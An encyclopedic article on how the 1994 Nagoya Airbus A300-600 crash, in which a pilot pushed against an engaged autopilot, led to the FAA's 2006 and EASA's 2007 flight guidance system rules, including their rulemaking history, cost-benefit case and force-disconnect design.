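# Pilot override of autopilots in transport aircraft certification after the 1994 Nagoya accident

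## Autopilots, trim and the certification rule before 1994

Pilot override of an autopilot is any attempt by a flight crew to prevent, oppose or alter what the autopilot is doing without first switching it off. Usually, a pilot pushes or pulls on the controls while the autopilot is still engaged. Since 2006, the United States certification rule for transport aircraft, section 25.1329, has prohibited autopilots from creating a potential hazard when a crew does this, and Europe later adopted its own rule. The earlier United States version, in force when an Airbus A300-600 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, on 26 April 1994, had no such provision. It required that pilots be able to disengage the autopilot quickly, on the assumption that they would do so.

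A manufacturer needs type certification, an aviation authority's approval of an aircraft design, before airlines can put a new model into service. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies transport aircraft, which include airliners and larger business jets, under binding rules in part 25 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The FAA also publishes advisory circulars, each of which describes one acceptable way to show compliance with a rule, and a manufacturer may propose another. In Europe, the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), a group of national regulators, based a parallel code called JAR-25 on part 25. Thirty-seven European countries accepted aircraft certificated to JAR-25, according to the FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2004), the proposal that led to the present American rule. The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA),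 established in September 2003, took over the JAA's work. Its code for large aeroplanes is CS-25, and its equivalent of an advisory circular is an acceptable means of compliance (AMC).

### How an autopilot controls pitch

An autopilot consists of servo actuators, which move the control surfaces, and circuits that make them move by the right amount. In a handbook for pilots, the FAA distinguishes the autopilot from the flight director, which does the harder calculations of how to intercept a course, change altitude, and track a radio beam in a crosswind. The flight director also displays its steering commands so that a pilot flying by hand can follow them. Many aircraft also have autothrust, which controls engine power.

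Crews direct the autopilot by selecting modes. One mode holds an altitude, and another follows the radio glide path down to a runway. Go-around mode, used to abandon a landing, commands a climb at high power.

Two surfaces at the tail control pitch, the angle of the nose above or below the horizon. The elevator is the smaller one, hinged to the back of the stabilizer. Pushing the control column forward swings the elevator down, which lifts the tail and lowers the nose. The stabilizer, the large horizontal surface in front of the elevator, is much more powerful, and on most airliners the whole of it can tilt. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), the official Japanese report on Nagoya, explains that on the A300-600 a degree of stabilizer movement has a considerably greater effect than a degree of elevator movement, because the stabilizer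 and elevators together have about three times the area of the elevators alone.

The stabilizer tilts because the tail has to supply a different force whenever the aircraft changes speed, extends its flaps or burns off fuel. A pilot could supply the difference with the elevator, but would have to keep pushing or pulling on the column for as long as the condition lasted. Trimming removes that load. The pilot presses a switch on the control wheel, the stabilizer moves, and the force on the column fades until the elevator can return to neutral.

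When the autopilot is flying, automatic trim does the same job. If the autopilot needs a sustained nose-up command, the trim function tilts the stabilizer nose-up so that the elevator no longer has to stay deflected. An aircraft is out of trim when it holds its path only because a pilot or a servo is applying a sustained input. If that input stops, the nose moves at once, by an amount that depends on how far the stabilizer is from its trimmed position.

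### Disengaging and overriding

A pilot normally disengages the autopilot by pressing a button on the control wheel, but it can also disengage automatically, for instance after a failure. Once the autopilot is disengaged, only the pilot controls the elevator, and the stabilizer stays where the automatic trim last put it.

An override leaves the autopilot engaged, so the pilot and the autopilot both command the aircraft, and the result depends on the design. Some autopilots drive the controls through a clutch that slips under enough force. Others have a force disconnect, which disengages the autopilot altogether. On the A300-600 that crashed at Nagoya, in go-around mode, force above a threshold on the control wheel mechanically separated the autopilot's actuator from the elevator, and the actuator reconnected when the pilot relaxed. The autopilot still controlled the stabilizer throughout,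 so the automatic trim could work against the pilot's elevator input.

According to the FAA, pilots may override an autopilot because of a system failure, by reflex to avoid oncoming traffic, or to help the engaged autopilot level off or slow a descent. Airbus had provided for the last of these on the A300-600 with what the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission calls a supervisory override function, which let a pilot help the autopilot capture a glide path or a radio course by applying force to the wheel. The commission thought the Nagoya crew might have wrongly concluded from experience with this function that they could override the autopilot in every phase of an approach.

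### The Nagoya accident

China Airlines Flight 140 was arriving from Taipei on the evening of 26 April 1994, with the first officer flying the approach by hand. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission found that at about 1,070 feet he inadvertently triggered the go lever, a small control beneath the knob of the thrust lever. The flight director changed to go-around mode, thrust rose, and the aircraft levelled off above the glide path. The captain told him to correct the descent. Thirteen seconds after the first officer triggered the lever, one of the two pilots engaged both autopilots, probably hoping to regain the glide path. The commission could not determine which pilot did this. Because the flight director was still in go-around mode, the autopilots engaged in that mode too.

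The first officer kept pushing the column to continue the approach. Over about 18 seconds, the automatic trim drove the stabilizer almost to its nose-up limit. He then disengaged the autopilots, but the stabilizer stayed where it was, and he told the captain that he still could not push the nose down. As the wing neared a stall, a protective function called alpha floor automatically increased thrust, which pitched the nose up further. The captain took over, tried to continue, then decided to go around. The aircraft climbed steeply until its nose was more than 50 degrees above the horizon, then stalled. It crashed beside the runway 100 seconds after the first officer had touched the lever, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

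The commission found no failure or malfunction that contributed to the accident. It attributed the accident to a chain or combination of twelve factors, including the conflict between the stabilizer and elevator, the lack of a warning that would actively alert the crew to that conflict, and the crew's poor understanding of the override function. A modification that would have disengaged the autopilots when the first officer pushed on the controls already existed, but China Airlines had not yet installed it.

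### What the old rule required

Until 2006, Section 25.1329, "Automatic pilot system", consisted of eight short paragraphs, which the FAA reprinted in its proposal. The first contained the main safeguard, which was that pilots had to be able to disengage the autopilot "quickly and positively", so that it could not hinder them in flying the aircraft. A later paragraph required a quick release control on both control wheels, on the side away from the throttles. A pilot could therefore reach it without letting go of the wheel or the throttles.

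Another paragraph of the rule required that the autopilot not produce hazardous loads on the airframe or hazardous deviations from the flight path within the range of adjustment available to the pilot, whether it was working normally or had malfunctioned. This requirement relied on the pilot to intervene, "assuming that corrective action begins within a reasonable period of time".

The remaining paragraphs required an indication to pilots of how the autopilot's actuator was aligned with the controls it was about to move, unless the system synchronized automatically. Manual controls had to be within reach and work in the natural direction. Where the autopilot exchanged signals with other equipment, interlocks had to prevent improper operation. If the autopilot could couple to navigation equipment, the crew needed an indication of the current mode, and the position of a selector switch did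 not satisfy this requirement.

The JAA's text was nearly identical. The FAA saw only one appreciable difference, a European requirement for a warning to each pilot when the autopilot disengaged, and American manufacturers were already fitting such a warning to satisfy a separate rule on unsafe operating conditions. Neither text addressed a pilot applying force to the controls while the autopilot was engaged, or limited what the automatic trim could do while that was happening.

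The equipment at Nagoya did what the old rule required. The cockpit display showed go-around mode, and the captain pointed it out to the first officer twice while the autopilots were engaged. The autopilots also disengaged when the first officer commanded it, but by then the aircraft was already badly out of trim.

The FAA's guidance circular, *Automatic Pilot Systems Approval* (1968), explains more clearly than the rule how a manufacturer showed compliance. The FAA did not cancel it until July 2006. It centred on malfunction tests, in which engineers fed the autopilot the worst signal that any single failure could produce, including a failure of the automatic trim. In climb, cruise and descent, the pilot had to wait three seconds after becoming aware of the fault before correcting it. In turns and on a low approach, the wait was one second. On the approach tests, the pilot could know the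 purpose of the flight but was not to be warned of the fault. The aircraft had to stay within its structural and speed limits and not deviate dangerously from its path.

The circular accepted two methods of recovery, "overpowering" the autopilot or using the quick disconnect. Overpowering, the older regulatory word for overriding by strength, meant moving the controls against the servo. The circular limited the force required to 50 pounds in pitch, 30 in roll and 150 on the rudder pedals, but only for aircraft with a certification basis from before 12 August 1957 and no disconnect button on the wheel. For any later airliner, the button was enough. A manufacturer following the circular did not have to determine what happened when a pilot pushed against an autopilot that was working normally.

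In Europe, the Joint Aviation Authorities' *Automatic-pilot System (Acceptable Means of Compliance)* adopted the same two methods and the same forces, and also required a demonstration of overpowering only where the wheel had no button. The United Kingdom kept a national variant without that exemption, under which a pilot had to be able to overpower the servos in every configuration and attitude demonstrated, even if the wheel had a button. British regulators evidently wanted pilots to be able to overpower the autopilot by force if the button failed.

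Even the British variant would probably not have exposed the hazard at Nagoya. It concerned the transient force a pilot needed to overcome the servos and the air loads during recovery from a fault, and the pilot began that recovery within a few seconds. At Nagoya there was no fault, the autopilots were engaged for about half a minute, and the automatic trim worked as designed. The tests covered a trim system that ran away on its own, but not one that correctly followed an autopilot mode the pilot was fighting.

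### The assumption that pilots disengage first

The FAA later explained the reasoning behind the old designs: "Designers assumed the pilot would always manually disengage the autopilot" before making inputs, if dissatisfied with its performance. The old rule makes sense under that assumption. If the pilot always presses the button and the autopilot stops, the only hazards left to regulate are a button that is hard to reach and a deviation that grows too large before the pilot reacts.

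The assumption had a basis in what airlines taught. AIN reported in *FAA issues revised autopilot standards* (2006) that professional crews learn that only one pilot, human or automatic, should operate the aircraft at a time. Yet in each of the cases that human-factors researchers and the National Transportation Safety Board, the American accident investigator, had examined, pilots took hold of the controls and tried to override the autopilot. Because these were all cases that had gone wrong, they don't show how often pilots override the autopilot in ordinary service, but they do show that training had not eliminated the habit.

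The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission described three incidents before the Nagoya accident, in 1985, 1989 and 1991, in which the crew of an A300 or A310 family aircraft used the control wheel in a way that conflicted with the automatic system and left the stabilizer out of trim. In all three, the crew had to deal with a rapidly changing attitude before they understood what was happening.

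The assumption holds only if the pilot knows that the autopilot is engaged, and it is uncertain whether the pilots at Nagoya did. There is no clear record of either pilot announcing the engagement. While the autopilots were on, the cockpit voice recorder three times picked up a sound that the commission took to be the trim switch on the control wheel, which has no effect when the autopilots are engaged. The first officer may have been trying to relieve the load on the column because he believed he was flying by hand, though the commission allowed that he might have pressed the switch involuntarily while pushing the column. The commission thought the captain either had not recognized that the autopilots were engaged, or had recognized it and believed he could keep overriding them, perhaps because of his years on the Boeing 747.

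A pilot also has to recognise that disengaging the autopilot is the necessary first step, and the A300-600 manual was confusing on this point. It presented the override function as protection against abnormal autopilot behaviour. In January 1991, Airbus added a caution that overriding the autopilot in pitch during landing or go-around mode could lead to a hazardous out-of-trim condition. The caution prohibited doing so when the autopilot was operating normally. The commission observed that pilots could read the manual as both recommending and prohibiting an override, with no criterion for telling when each applied. A crew that finds the nose rising against its wishes cannot reasonably be expected to know whether the autopilot has failed or is operating normally in a mode they forgot to cancel.

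### Light aircraft and helicopters

The rules for other classes of aircraft show that regulators had considered whether a pilot could overpower the autopilot, and had reached different conclusions. For light aeroplanes, section 23.1329, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), required either that pilots could disengage the autopilot quickly and positively or that one pilot could overpower it sufficiently to control the aeroplane. Only designers who chose the first option had to fit a quick release button on the wheel or stick.

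This choice already existed in the FAA's *Automatic Pilot Systems Approval (Non-Transport)* (1965), which provided for aircraft without a disconnect. It applied the limits of 50, 30 and 150 pounds to the first moments of overpowering the autopilot. If there was no disconnect, any prolonged force had to stay within the limits in the general rule on control forces. The choice ended with the FAA's *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016), which replaced part 23's prescriptive design requirements with performance-based standards.

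The rule for transport helicopters was the strictest. An older text of section 29.1329 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Automatic pilot system*, required both that one pilot be able to overpower the autopilot and that each pilot be able to disengage it. The current text in the eCFR, *Automatic pilot and flight guidance system*, still requires that one pilot be able to overpower it. Of the three American rules, only the one for transport aeroplanes did not mention overpowering.

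It is doubtful that the helicopter rule, or the second option for light aircraft, would have saved Flight 140. The first officer did overpower the autopilots, at least at the elevator. For a time the aircraft descended as he wanted, from about 1,040 feet to about 700, although both autopilots were engaged in a mode that commanded a climb. The light-aircraft circular came nearest to his situation, because it covered the case of a pilot who has to keep pushing. It limited prolonged force to protect the pilot's arms, but it did not limit how far the stabilizer could move while the pilot pushed.

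## How the accident led to new rules in the United States and Europe

On 31 August 1994, four months after the accident, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) sent the FAA the first proposals for change. They concerned the Airbus A300 and A310, not the certification rule. The NTSB had not sent a representative to Nagoya, but the Japanese commission had shared the recorder data with its staff. The NTSB concluded that the accident would probably not have happened if the autopilot had disengaged when the pilot pushed the column, or if an alert had warned the crew that the stabilizer was moving.

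The NTSB reached this view partly by comparing designs. On the A300-600, a force of about 33 pounds on the column disengaged the autopilot above 1,500 feet, but not below that height in landing or go-around mode. Boeing and Douglas autopilots disengaged in several ways at any altitude and in any mode, for example when the pilot's elevator command differed from the autopilot's. Those aircraft also often had a horn, light or message to warn of stabilizer movement, while the A300's automatic trim moved the stabilizer almost silently.

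In June 1993 Airbus had published the modification that China Airlines had not yet installed. It let pilots disengage the autopilot by force in the landing and go-around modes too, but only above 400 feet, because Airbus considered that a pilot below that height would need only slight inputs. The NTSB objected that the stabilizer would still have time to reach its limit before the aircraft landed. It asked the FAA to require training on the hazard of fighting the autopilot. It also asked the FAA to have the A300 and A310 modified so that the autopilot would disengage in response to a specified pilot input at any altitude and in any mode, and so that the crew would get an alert whenever the stabilizer moved, whatever had commanded it. The FAA responded to the training request with a bulletin, *Recurrent Training on the Hazard of Attempting to Counter Autopilot Commands* (1995), which took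 effect the following May.

The French accident investigator, the Bureau Enquetes-Accidents, drew on seven accidents and incidents for a recommendation dated 24 January 1995. It appears in the *Recommendations* from the bureau's report on a Boeing 747-400 that ran into the lagoon at Tahiti in September 1993. In each of the seven events, a pilot had overridden an automatic system or acted against the flight director, sometimes without realising it. Five of the aircraft were A300s or A310s. At Tahiti, the pilot held the Boeing's thrust levers at idle against an autothrust system that had started a go-around. One lever slipped out of his hand about two seconds before touchdown, and that engine went to full thrust.

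The bureau recommended a study of how to maintain the pilot's priority over automatic flight systems "under all circumstances". Designers could do this by disengaging the automatic system when the pilot contradicted it, by alerting the crew to the contradiction, or both. The recommendation went further than the NTSB's letter because it included autothrust and applied to every manufacturer. It also went further than the eventual rule, which prohibits the autopilot from creating a hazard during an override but doesn't give the pilot priority as such.

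The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Safety Recommendations* followed in July 1996, with the final Japanese report. The commission asked Airbus to review the A300-600R's autopilot so that crews could safely control the aircraft by applying force to the controls at any altitude and in any phase of flight. Like the NTSB, it asked for a warning about the stabilizer. It also requested a function that the NTSB had not, to prevent a long override from leaving the aircraft badly out of trim.

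The commission also asked Taiwan's aviation authorities to have China Airlines improve its training, but it doubted that training would be enough. It reasoned that stress restricts people's ability to think, so routine training can only partly prepare a crew for an emergency involving functions they rarely use. It therefore wanted the French authority and Airbus to review the whole automatic flight system in light of how pilots behave in emergencies. The old certification rule had relied on pilots remembering under pressure to press the autopilot disconnect button first, which the commission doubted they would do.

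### The Human Factors Team

By then the FAA had finished a broader study, prompted mainly by the Nagoya accident, according to the agency's 2004 proposal. It had formed a Human Factors Team, with representatives of NASA and the JAA and advisers from three American universities, to examine how crews interact with automation in the current generation of transport aircraft. The team issued its report, *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems*, on 18 June 1996.

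Crews often told the team about automation "surprises", when the equipment did something they had not expected. They commonly wondered why it had done that, what it was doing now and what it would do next. For every aircraft in the study, the researchers heard concerns about crews losing track of the active mode. They also found that pilots differed over how much automation to use in an unusual situation and whether to switch it off, so a manufacturer could be wrong to assume that all pilots would respond in the same way.

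The team blamed poor communication between the organisations involved, and design, training and regulatory processes that paid too little attention to human performance. It observed that people readily agree that designers should avoid potentially hazardous situations, but find it much harder to agree on how. EASA's *Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) No 18/2006* (2006) later recounted that one of the team's many recommendations was to update the regulatory standards for flight guidance systems. The FAA's list of safety issues that a new rule could address included hazardous transients after a pilot overrides an engaged autopilot.

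In the report, the FAA took the view that the problem was not confined to any one aircraft type, manufacturer or airline. In 1994 the NTSB had asked only for changes to the autopilots of the A300 and A310, which it described as significantly different from those of other large airliners. Later events supported the FAA's view. In July 1996 and June 1997, two McDonnell Douglas MD-11s suffered upsets (sudden departures from controlled flight) that injured 17 people in total. The NTSB found that both upsets occurred when crew members made manual inputs with the autopilot engaged. Douglas was one of the two manufacturers whose designs the NTSB had compared favourably with those of Airbus. In 1999 the NTSB recommended that the FAA require all new transport autopilots to prevent such upsets.

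### The joint working group

The FAA wanted a common rule with Europe. Where the two codes differed, a manufacturer selling in both markets had to satisfy both, which often raised its costs without making the aircraft safer. The FAA and JAA had been harmonizing their standards since 1988. From 1992 the FAA gave this work to its Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee, which had 74 member organizations from across the industry.

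In a notice of 28 August 1997, the FAA gave the committee 18 months to update and harmonize the rules on autopilots and flight directors, and to resolve the relevant recommendations from the NTSB, the Human Factors Team and a similar JAA group (FAA, *Task 1*, 1997). The committee set up a new working group of regulators and industry representatives from the United States and Europe.

The group compiled a list of eleven accidents and incidents, from 1985 to 1999, that its proposed rule might have prevented or made less severe. The list included Nagoya and events involving two Boeing 747s, the two MD-11s, an ATR-72 turboprop and two Dassault Falcon 900 business jets. The group called this a "very subjective assessment" and would not say that the rule would definitely have prevented any of them.

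The group finished in April 2002, more than three years late. At its fifteenth plenary meeting, in Phoenix that January, manufacturers were still concerned that the rule would force them to repeat flight tests in icing conditions when they replaced an autopilot, and to fit smaller aircraft with extra sensors for the new speed protection. These last disputes were not about override, but the manufacturers were ready to submit a formal minority opinion. To avoid this, the FAA and JAA offered to explain in the preamble that they intended neither requirement, and three manufacturers' associations sent in their preferred wording.

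### Amendment 25-119

The FAA published its proposal on 13 August 2004, after revising some of the group's text. For example, it tightened the limits on transients and replaced "unsafe condition" with "potential hazard" in the paragraph on override. Ten commenters responded. Dassault disputed the FAA's description of an override as a normal event, and Canada's aviation authority objected to the definition of a significant transient, but the FAA kept both. It clarified one paragraph, on speed protection, and published the final rule, Amendment 25-119, on 11 April 2006. The rule took effect on 11 May.

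The new section 25.1329, "Flight guidance system", has fourteen paragraphs instead of eight. It covers autothrust and flight directors as well as autopilots, and the FAA deleted the separate section on flight directors. Each control wheel must still have a quick disengagement control for the autopilot, and the thrust levers must now have one for autothrust. One new paragraph prohibits the autopilot from creating a potential hazard when the crew applies an override force to the flight controls, and another does the same for autothrust and the thrust levers. Others limit the transient when an automatic function disengages and require a warning to each pilot when the autopilot disengages.

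The FAA makes two errors in the preamble, where it explains the rule's origins. The first is saying that NTSB recommendation A-92-035 resulted from the Nagoya accident. The NTSB numbers its recommendations by year, so this one dates from 1992, two years before the accident. Its subject doesn't fit Nagoya either, because the NTSB was asking for guidance on autopilot failures that change an aircraft's attitude too slowly for the crew to notice, and the autopilots at Nagoya had not failed.

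The second error concerns why the FAA formed the Human Factors Team. The preamble lists A-92-035 with two later recommendations, A-98-098 and A-99-043, and then says the FAA formed the team in response to "these NTSB safety recommendations" and to several incidents and accidents. But the team reported in June 1996, before the NTSB issued either of the later recommendations. The 2004 proposal correctly attributed the team's formation to the incidents and accidents alone. It quoted the three recommendations separately and did not connect any of them to Nagoya.

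Neither error affects the legal requirements, but the first misrepresents what the NTSB wanted after Nagoya. The NTSB had asked for an autopilot that disengages when the pilot opposes it and an alert when the stabilizer moves, but the preamble implies that it responded to the accident by requesting guidance on slow autopilot failures. The NTSB's three recommendations of August 1994 are not among those quoted in the proposal or the final rule, or in the working group's list of those it had considered. The group may have left them out because they concerned aircraft already in service, although it did list one that called for modifying the MD-11.

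### Adoption in Europe

European regulators published a proposal before the FAA did but adopted the rule later. The JAA put the working group's text into NPA 25F-344, dated 26 March 2003, and invited comments from 1 July to 1 October. On 28 September, EASA took over certification and the code, so the JAA could no longer complete the change by amending JAR-25. The first issue of CS-25, in October 2003, still had the old autopilot rule.

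EASA took up the project on 5 July 2004 in its *Terms of Reference* (2004). Its own proposal, NPA 18/2006, was dated 8 January 2007 despite its number. Because the JAA had already consulted on the text, EASA allowed six weeks for comments instead of the usual three months and did not need a new impact assessment. EASA's *Comment Response Document (CRD) to Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 18/2006* (2007) records 28 comments from eight organisations.

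A late question about collision warnings could have delayed the rule again. After a near mid-air collision, accident investigators in one member state had asked EASA to consider whether the way autopilots level off sets off unnecessary warnings. EASA asked for suggestions on how to cover this in the new text. Airbus and Boeing warned against a quick fix and proposed a separate working group, and EASA deferred the question to a later project.

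EASA adopted the rule on 20 December 2007 by *ED Decision 2007/020/R* (2007). EASA's *Explanatory Note CS-25 Amendment 4* (2007) confirms that the amendment added the new flight guidance text to CS-25, 19 months after the American rule took effect. The European and American wording differs. EASA's proposal kept "unsafe condition" in both paragraphs on override and did not include the FAA's late clarification on speed protection. The FAA still considered the rules harmonized, because it uses that term for rules that have the same effect and allow a single certification.

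### Why the American rule took twelve years

The time between the accident and the American rule divides as follows.

| Stage | Period | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Accident to Human Factors Team report | April 1994 to June 1996 | 26 |
| Report to tasking of the working group | June 1996 to August 1997 | 14 |
| Tasking to the group's recommendation | August 1997 to April 2002 | 56 |
| Recommendation to FAA proposal | April 2002 to August 2004 | 28 |
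| Proposal to rule in force | August 2004 to May 2006 | 21 |

The working group took the longest, probably because its task went far beyond override. It also dealt with autothrust, flight directors, speed protection, icing and head-up displays, and it needed agreement between two authorities and the manufacturers. New evidence arrived while it was still working in 1999, the year it was due to finish. The NTSB made its recommendation on override for all new aircraft that year, and both Falcon 900 events happened that autumn. In November 1999 the FAA and JAA began an accelerated programme called Fast Track Harmonization, which included this project, but the American rule still took more than six years.

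The rule was also less urgent because authorities could correct the A300 without it. They can order changes to aircraft in service through airworthiness directives, and by August 1994 the French authority was already preparing one. The new rule was for future designs, so the delay mattered for aircraft that manufacturers certificated under the old text in the meantime. The effect on those aircraft is hard to judge because, according to the FAA, the larger airliners already met the rule's key provisions voluntarily by 2006.

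### The alternatives the FAA rejected

The FAA described four major alternatives in its proposal. The simplest was to combine the existing American and European rules, taking the stricter requirement wherever they differed. Industry could have adopted this easily, but the FAA considered both rules out of date because they relied on old assumptions about how well crews monitor an autopilot and did not cover the complex, integrated systems in newer aircraft. Since the only significant difference between the two was Europe's disengagement warning, this option would have left override unregulated.

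The FAA also considered extending the rule to all automatic control and guidance, including the flight management system, which plans the route. It accepted that a fully integrated system would be safer, since no part would work against another. However, the extension went beyond the committee's task, would have needed agreement from several other working groups, and would probably have cost too much for smaller aircraft.

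A third alternative was full envelope protection, which would stop the aircraft from exceeding set limits of speed, pitch, bank and load, or warn the crew when it did. The FAA chose to require only speed protection because it considered speed the main issue in the accidents and incidents. The FAA's working group had also said that it made little sense to require full protection when the autopilot was engaged but not when a pilot was flying by hand.

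The last was to require autothrust to switch itself on when speed fell too low. Many aircraft don't have autothrust. On others, the crew must arm it with a switch, which prevents it from starting when that would be dangerous, such as on the ground.

None of these alternatives was a different way of handling override. The FAA did not list the NTSB's preferred solution, a requirement that every autopilot disengage under force, as a separate option. The final rule allows that design but does not require it. The FAA did explain that it had not prohibited pilots from overriding the autopilot because an override might be the crew's last resort after some failures or in an emergency manoeuvre to avoid a collision.

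### The cost-benefit case

American agencies have to show that the benefits of a regulation justify its costs. The FAA assumed that large airliners would need little or no change, and no American manufacturer was building regional jets or turboprops of this class, so that left business jets certificated to part 25. The FAA therefore had to justify the rule by the accidents it would prevent in business jets, although the rule was prompted by an airliner accident that killed 264 people.

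The FAA assumed that manufacturers would handle override by adding a force sensor to the control column, at a cost of $200,000 for each new type and $12,000 for each aircraft. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association, which represents business-jet makers, gave the working group the same figures. The group's report left the spaces for two other companies' estimates blank.

The FAA assumed four new aircraft types and estimated the total cost at $116.5 million, which implies about 2,200 aircraft. On those assumptions, the cost breaks down by provision of the rule as follows.

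| Provision | Per new type | Per aircraft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override (force sensor) | $200,000 | $12,000 | $27.2 million |
| Speed protection | $210,000 | $40,000 | $88.8 million |
| Crew awareness and alerts | $120,000 | minimal | $0.5 million |
| All provisions | $530,000 | $52,000 | $116.5 million |

The FAA then converted the total to present value, which gives less weight to money spent or saved further in the future. At a discount rate of 7% a year, the cost was $76.6 million. The FAA valued each avoided accident at $40 million, based on ten deaths at $3 million each and a $10 million aircraft.

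Without discounting, preventing three accidents would cover the cost. The FAA calculated that it would take about seven at a 7% discount rate, because manufacturers would pay for the equipment within eleven years, while the avoided accidents would be spread over the 34 years the aircraft were flying. After discounting, the FAA in effect valued an average avoided accident at about $11 million.

To show that seven was plausible, the FAA extrapolated from the four events involving business jets that it had found in the 20 years from 1983 to 2002. That rate of one every five years gave 6.8 events in 34 years, which the FAA rounded to the seven it needed.

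The arithmetic is correct, but it counts incidents as accidents. In 2004 the FAA called the four events "accidents or serious incidents". In 2006 it said there had been no "directly-aligned" accidents, only four incidents that involved autopilot disengagement, improper pilot procedures or both. For the benefits to equal the costs, every future event of this kind would have to destroy an aircraft and kill ten people, and the rule would have to prevent every one. The FAA argued that the incidents "could just as easily have been accidents", but gave no evidence that incidents would become accidents so often. If one in four would have been a fatal crash, the rule would prevent fewer than two accidents in 34 years, and the benefits would cover about a quarter of the costs.

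The projection also rests on only four events in 20 years. Even if the underlying risk stayed the same, that count would be statistically compatible with anything from about two to 17 events in the next 34 years. The FAA projected a rate per year, not per aircraft or per hour flown. The four events happened among the business jets flying in the 1980s and 1990s, but the rule would protect only about 2,200 new ones, which would enter service over a decade and retire after 25 years. Without a comparison of how much the two groups fly, it isn't clear whether the projection of seven events is too high or too low. The FAA expected more sophisticated autopilots to increase the risk, but did not estimate by how much.

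The FAA may also have missed evidence in its favour. Its working group classified one of the two Falcon 900 events, at Bucharest in September 1999, as an accident. The event involved a business jet and fell within the 20-year period. The FAA may have excluded it because the aircraft was French and the agency's cost estimate covered only American-built jets, but the agency gave no reason in its summary.

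The case for the rule looked closer than it had two years earlier because the FAA changed its main discount rate. In 2004 it used only a 3% rate, at which avoiding four accidents was enough to justify the rule, and the projection was seven. The final rule used 7% for its main calculation, which left no margin, and kept 3% as an alternative.

The projection is therefore a weak justification for the whole package. It justifies the override provision alone considerably better, because speed protection accounted for more than three-quarters of the cost. The force sensor's share is about $18 million at present value, which avoiding two accidents would cover. About a quarter of the projected events would still have to be fatal crashes that the sensor would have prevented, but this is much easier to believe than that all of them would be.

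## Disengaging the autopilot by force on the controls

One way to protect a pilot who pushes against an engaged autopilot is to have the autopilot disconnect, but the 2006 rule does not require this. Paragraph (l) of section 25.1329, still in force in June 2026 according to the eCFR's *Flight guidance system*, provides only that the autopilot "may not create a potential hazard" when the crew applies an override force. A manufacturer could comply with an autopilot that never yields to force, if it could demonstrate that pushing against the autopilot and then releasing the controls was not dangerous.

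The preference for force disconnect comes from the guidance circular that accompanies the rule, the FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014). It advises that an autopilot "should" disengage if the crew overrides it with significant force. In the circular, "should" refers to its own method of compliance, which is optional, and "must" refers to the rule. The circular also covers autopilots that no amount of force will disengage. For these, neither a sustained override nor an abrupt release of the controls may lead to a potential hazard, and the manufacturer may rely partly on an alert and a crew procedure to prevent one.

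The FAA encouraged force disconnects in new autopilots but did not require them. *SE032*, a page on the aviation safety website SKYbrary, could suggest otherwise. It describes a recommendation that new autopilots "yield control to significant manual flight control forces", gives force disconnects as the example, and lists the work as completed through the revised rule and the circular. But the recommendation was for regulations and guidance that would "ensure or encourage" such designs, so encouragement was enough to meet it.

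Manufacturers still have a practical reason to choose disengagement by force. If the autopilot disengages within moments, they have only a brief conflict between pilot and autopilot to analyse. Otherwise, they have to show that the aircraft remains safe however long the pilot keeps pushing. In its cost estimate for the rule, the FAA assumed that business-jet makers would fit force sensors.

### From the push to the warning

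In a force disconnect, a sensor measures how hard a pilot pushes, pulls or turns the controls, and the system compares that force with a threshold. If the force exceeds the threshold, the autopilot disengages and its servo stops driving the control surface, which then responds only to the pilot's inputs. A light and a sound alert both pilots that the autopilot is off.

Autopilot designs differ in which pilot inputs disengage them. The methods the NTSB listed in 1994 for Boeing and Douglas aircraft included a pitch or roll force on the column and any use of the stabilizer trim switch. A pilot could therefore disengage some of these autopilots by trying to trim, without pushing hard on the column.

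The FAA points out that the force needed to disengage the autopilot may differ from the force needed to move the elevator. A pilot may feel the column move and see the nose respond while the autopilot is still engaged. This happened at Nagoya, where the first officer's push moved the elevators and brought the aircraft down towards the glide path. The aircraft's response is therefore poor evidence that the autopilot has disengaged, and the crew needs a separate signal.

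When the autopilot disengages, the rule requires a visual and an auditory warning to each pilot, distinct from every other warning in the cockpit. The FAA wants the sound to last long enough for the crew to recognise it, but not so long that it interferes with their conversation. The sound should continue until a pilot presses the quick disengagement button, re-engages the autopilot or silences it by another acceptable means. The FAA classes this alert as a warning because a pilot must take manual control immediately. When autothrust disengages, the rule requires a caution, the next level down.

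When a pilot pushes on the controls to disengage the autopilot, the warning confirms that the pilot now has sole control. If the push was accidental, the warning may be the crew's only indication that nobody is flying the aircraft.

### How much force is enough

The FAA lets the manufacturer decide what counts as a significant force, but describes it as one "consistent with an intention to overpower the autopilot" by either pilot or both. A gentle bump to the column as a pilot gets into or out of the seat in cruise should not disengage the autopilot.

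The circular gives only one figure, 25 pounds (about 111 newtons), which the FAA had found to be a significant force at the column or wheel on some aircraft types for operations other than the approach. The FAA had also accepted higher forces, which the circular does not specify, on some aircraft for certain approach, landing and go-around operations, to reduce nuisance disconnects. The corresponding forces may differ on a sidestick, the small hand controller that replaces the column in some cockpits.

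If the force threshold is too low, the autopilot disengages when nobody wants it to. In cruise, that is mostly an annoyance, but on an automatic approach in fog, a pilot suddenly has to fly by hand, close to the ground, with little to see outside.

If the threshold is too high, a pilot can push hard without disconnecting the autopilot, and both continue to command the aircraft. The FAA recognises that a pilot may also override the autopilot with a small, slow and sustained force, either inadvertently or to "assist" it in a manoeuvre. Force disconnect gives no protection below the threshold, so safety depends on what the automatic trim does while the pilot is applying force.

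The FAA allows higher disengagement forces close to the ground, where the crew has the least height to recover from a conflict with the autopilot. The allowance also covers go-around, the mode in which the Nagoya autopilots were engaged. It is still stricter than that aircraft's logic, under which no force on the controls would have disengaged the autopilots in go-around mode at that height. However, the circular sets no upper limit on the force, so only the rule's general ban on potential hazards prevents a manufacturer from choosing a threshold that a pilot would struggle to reach.

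Some aircraft engage more than one autopilot in certain phases of flight, and a pilot may then need more force to override them. Both autopilots were engaged at Nagoya.

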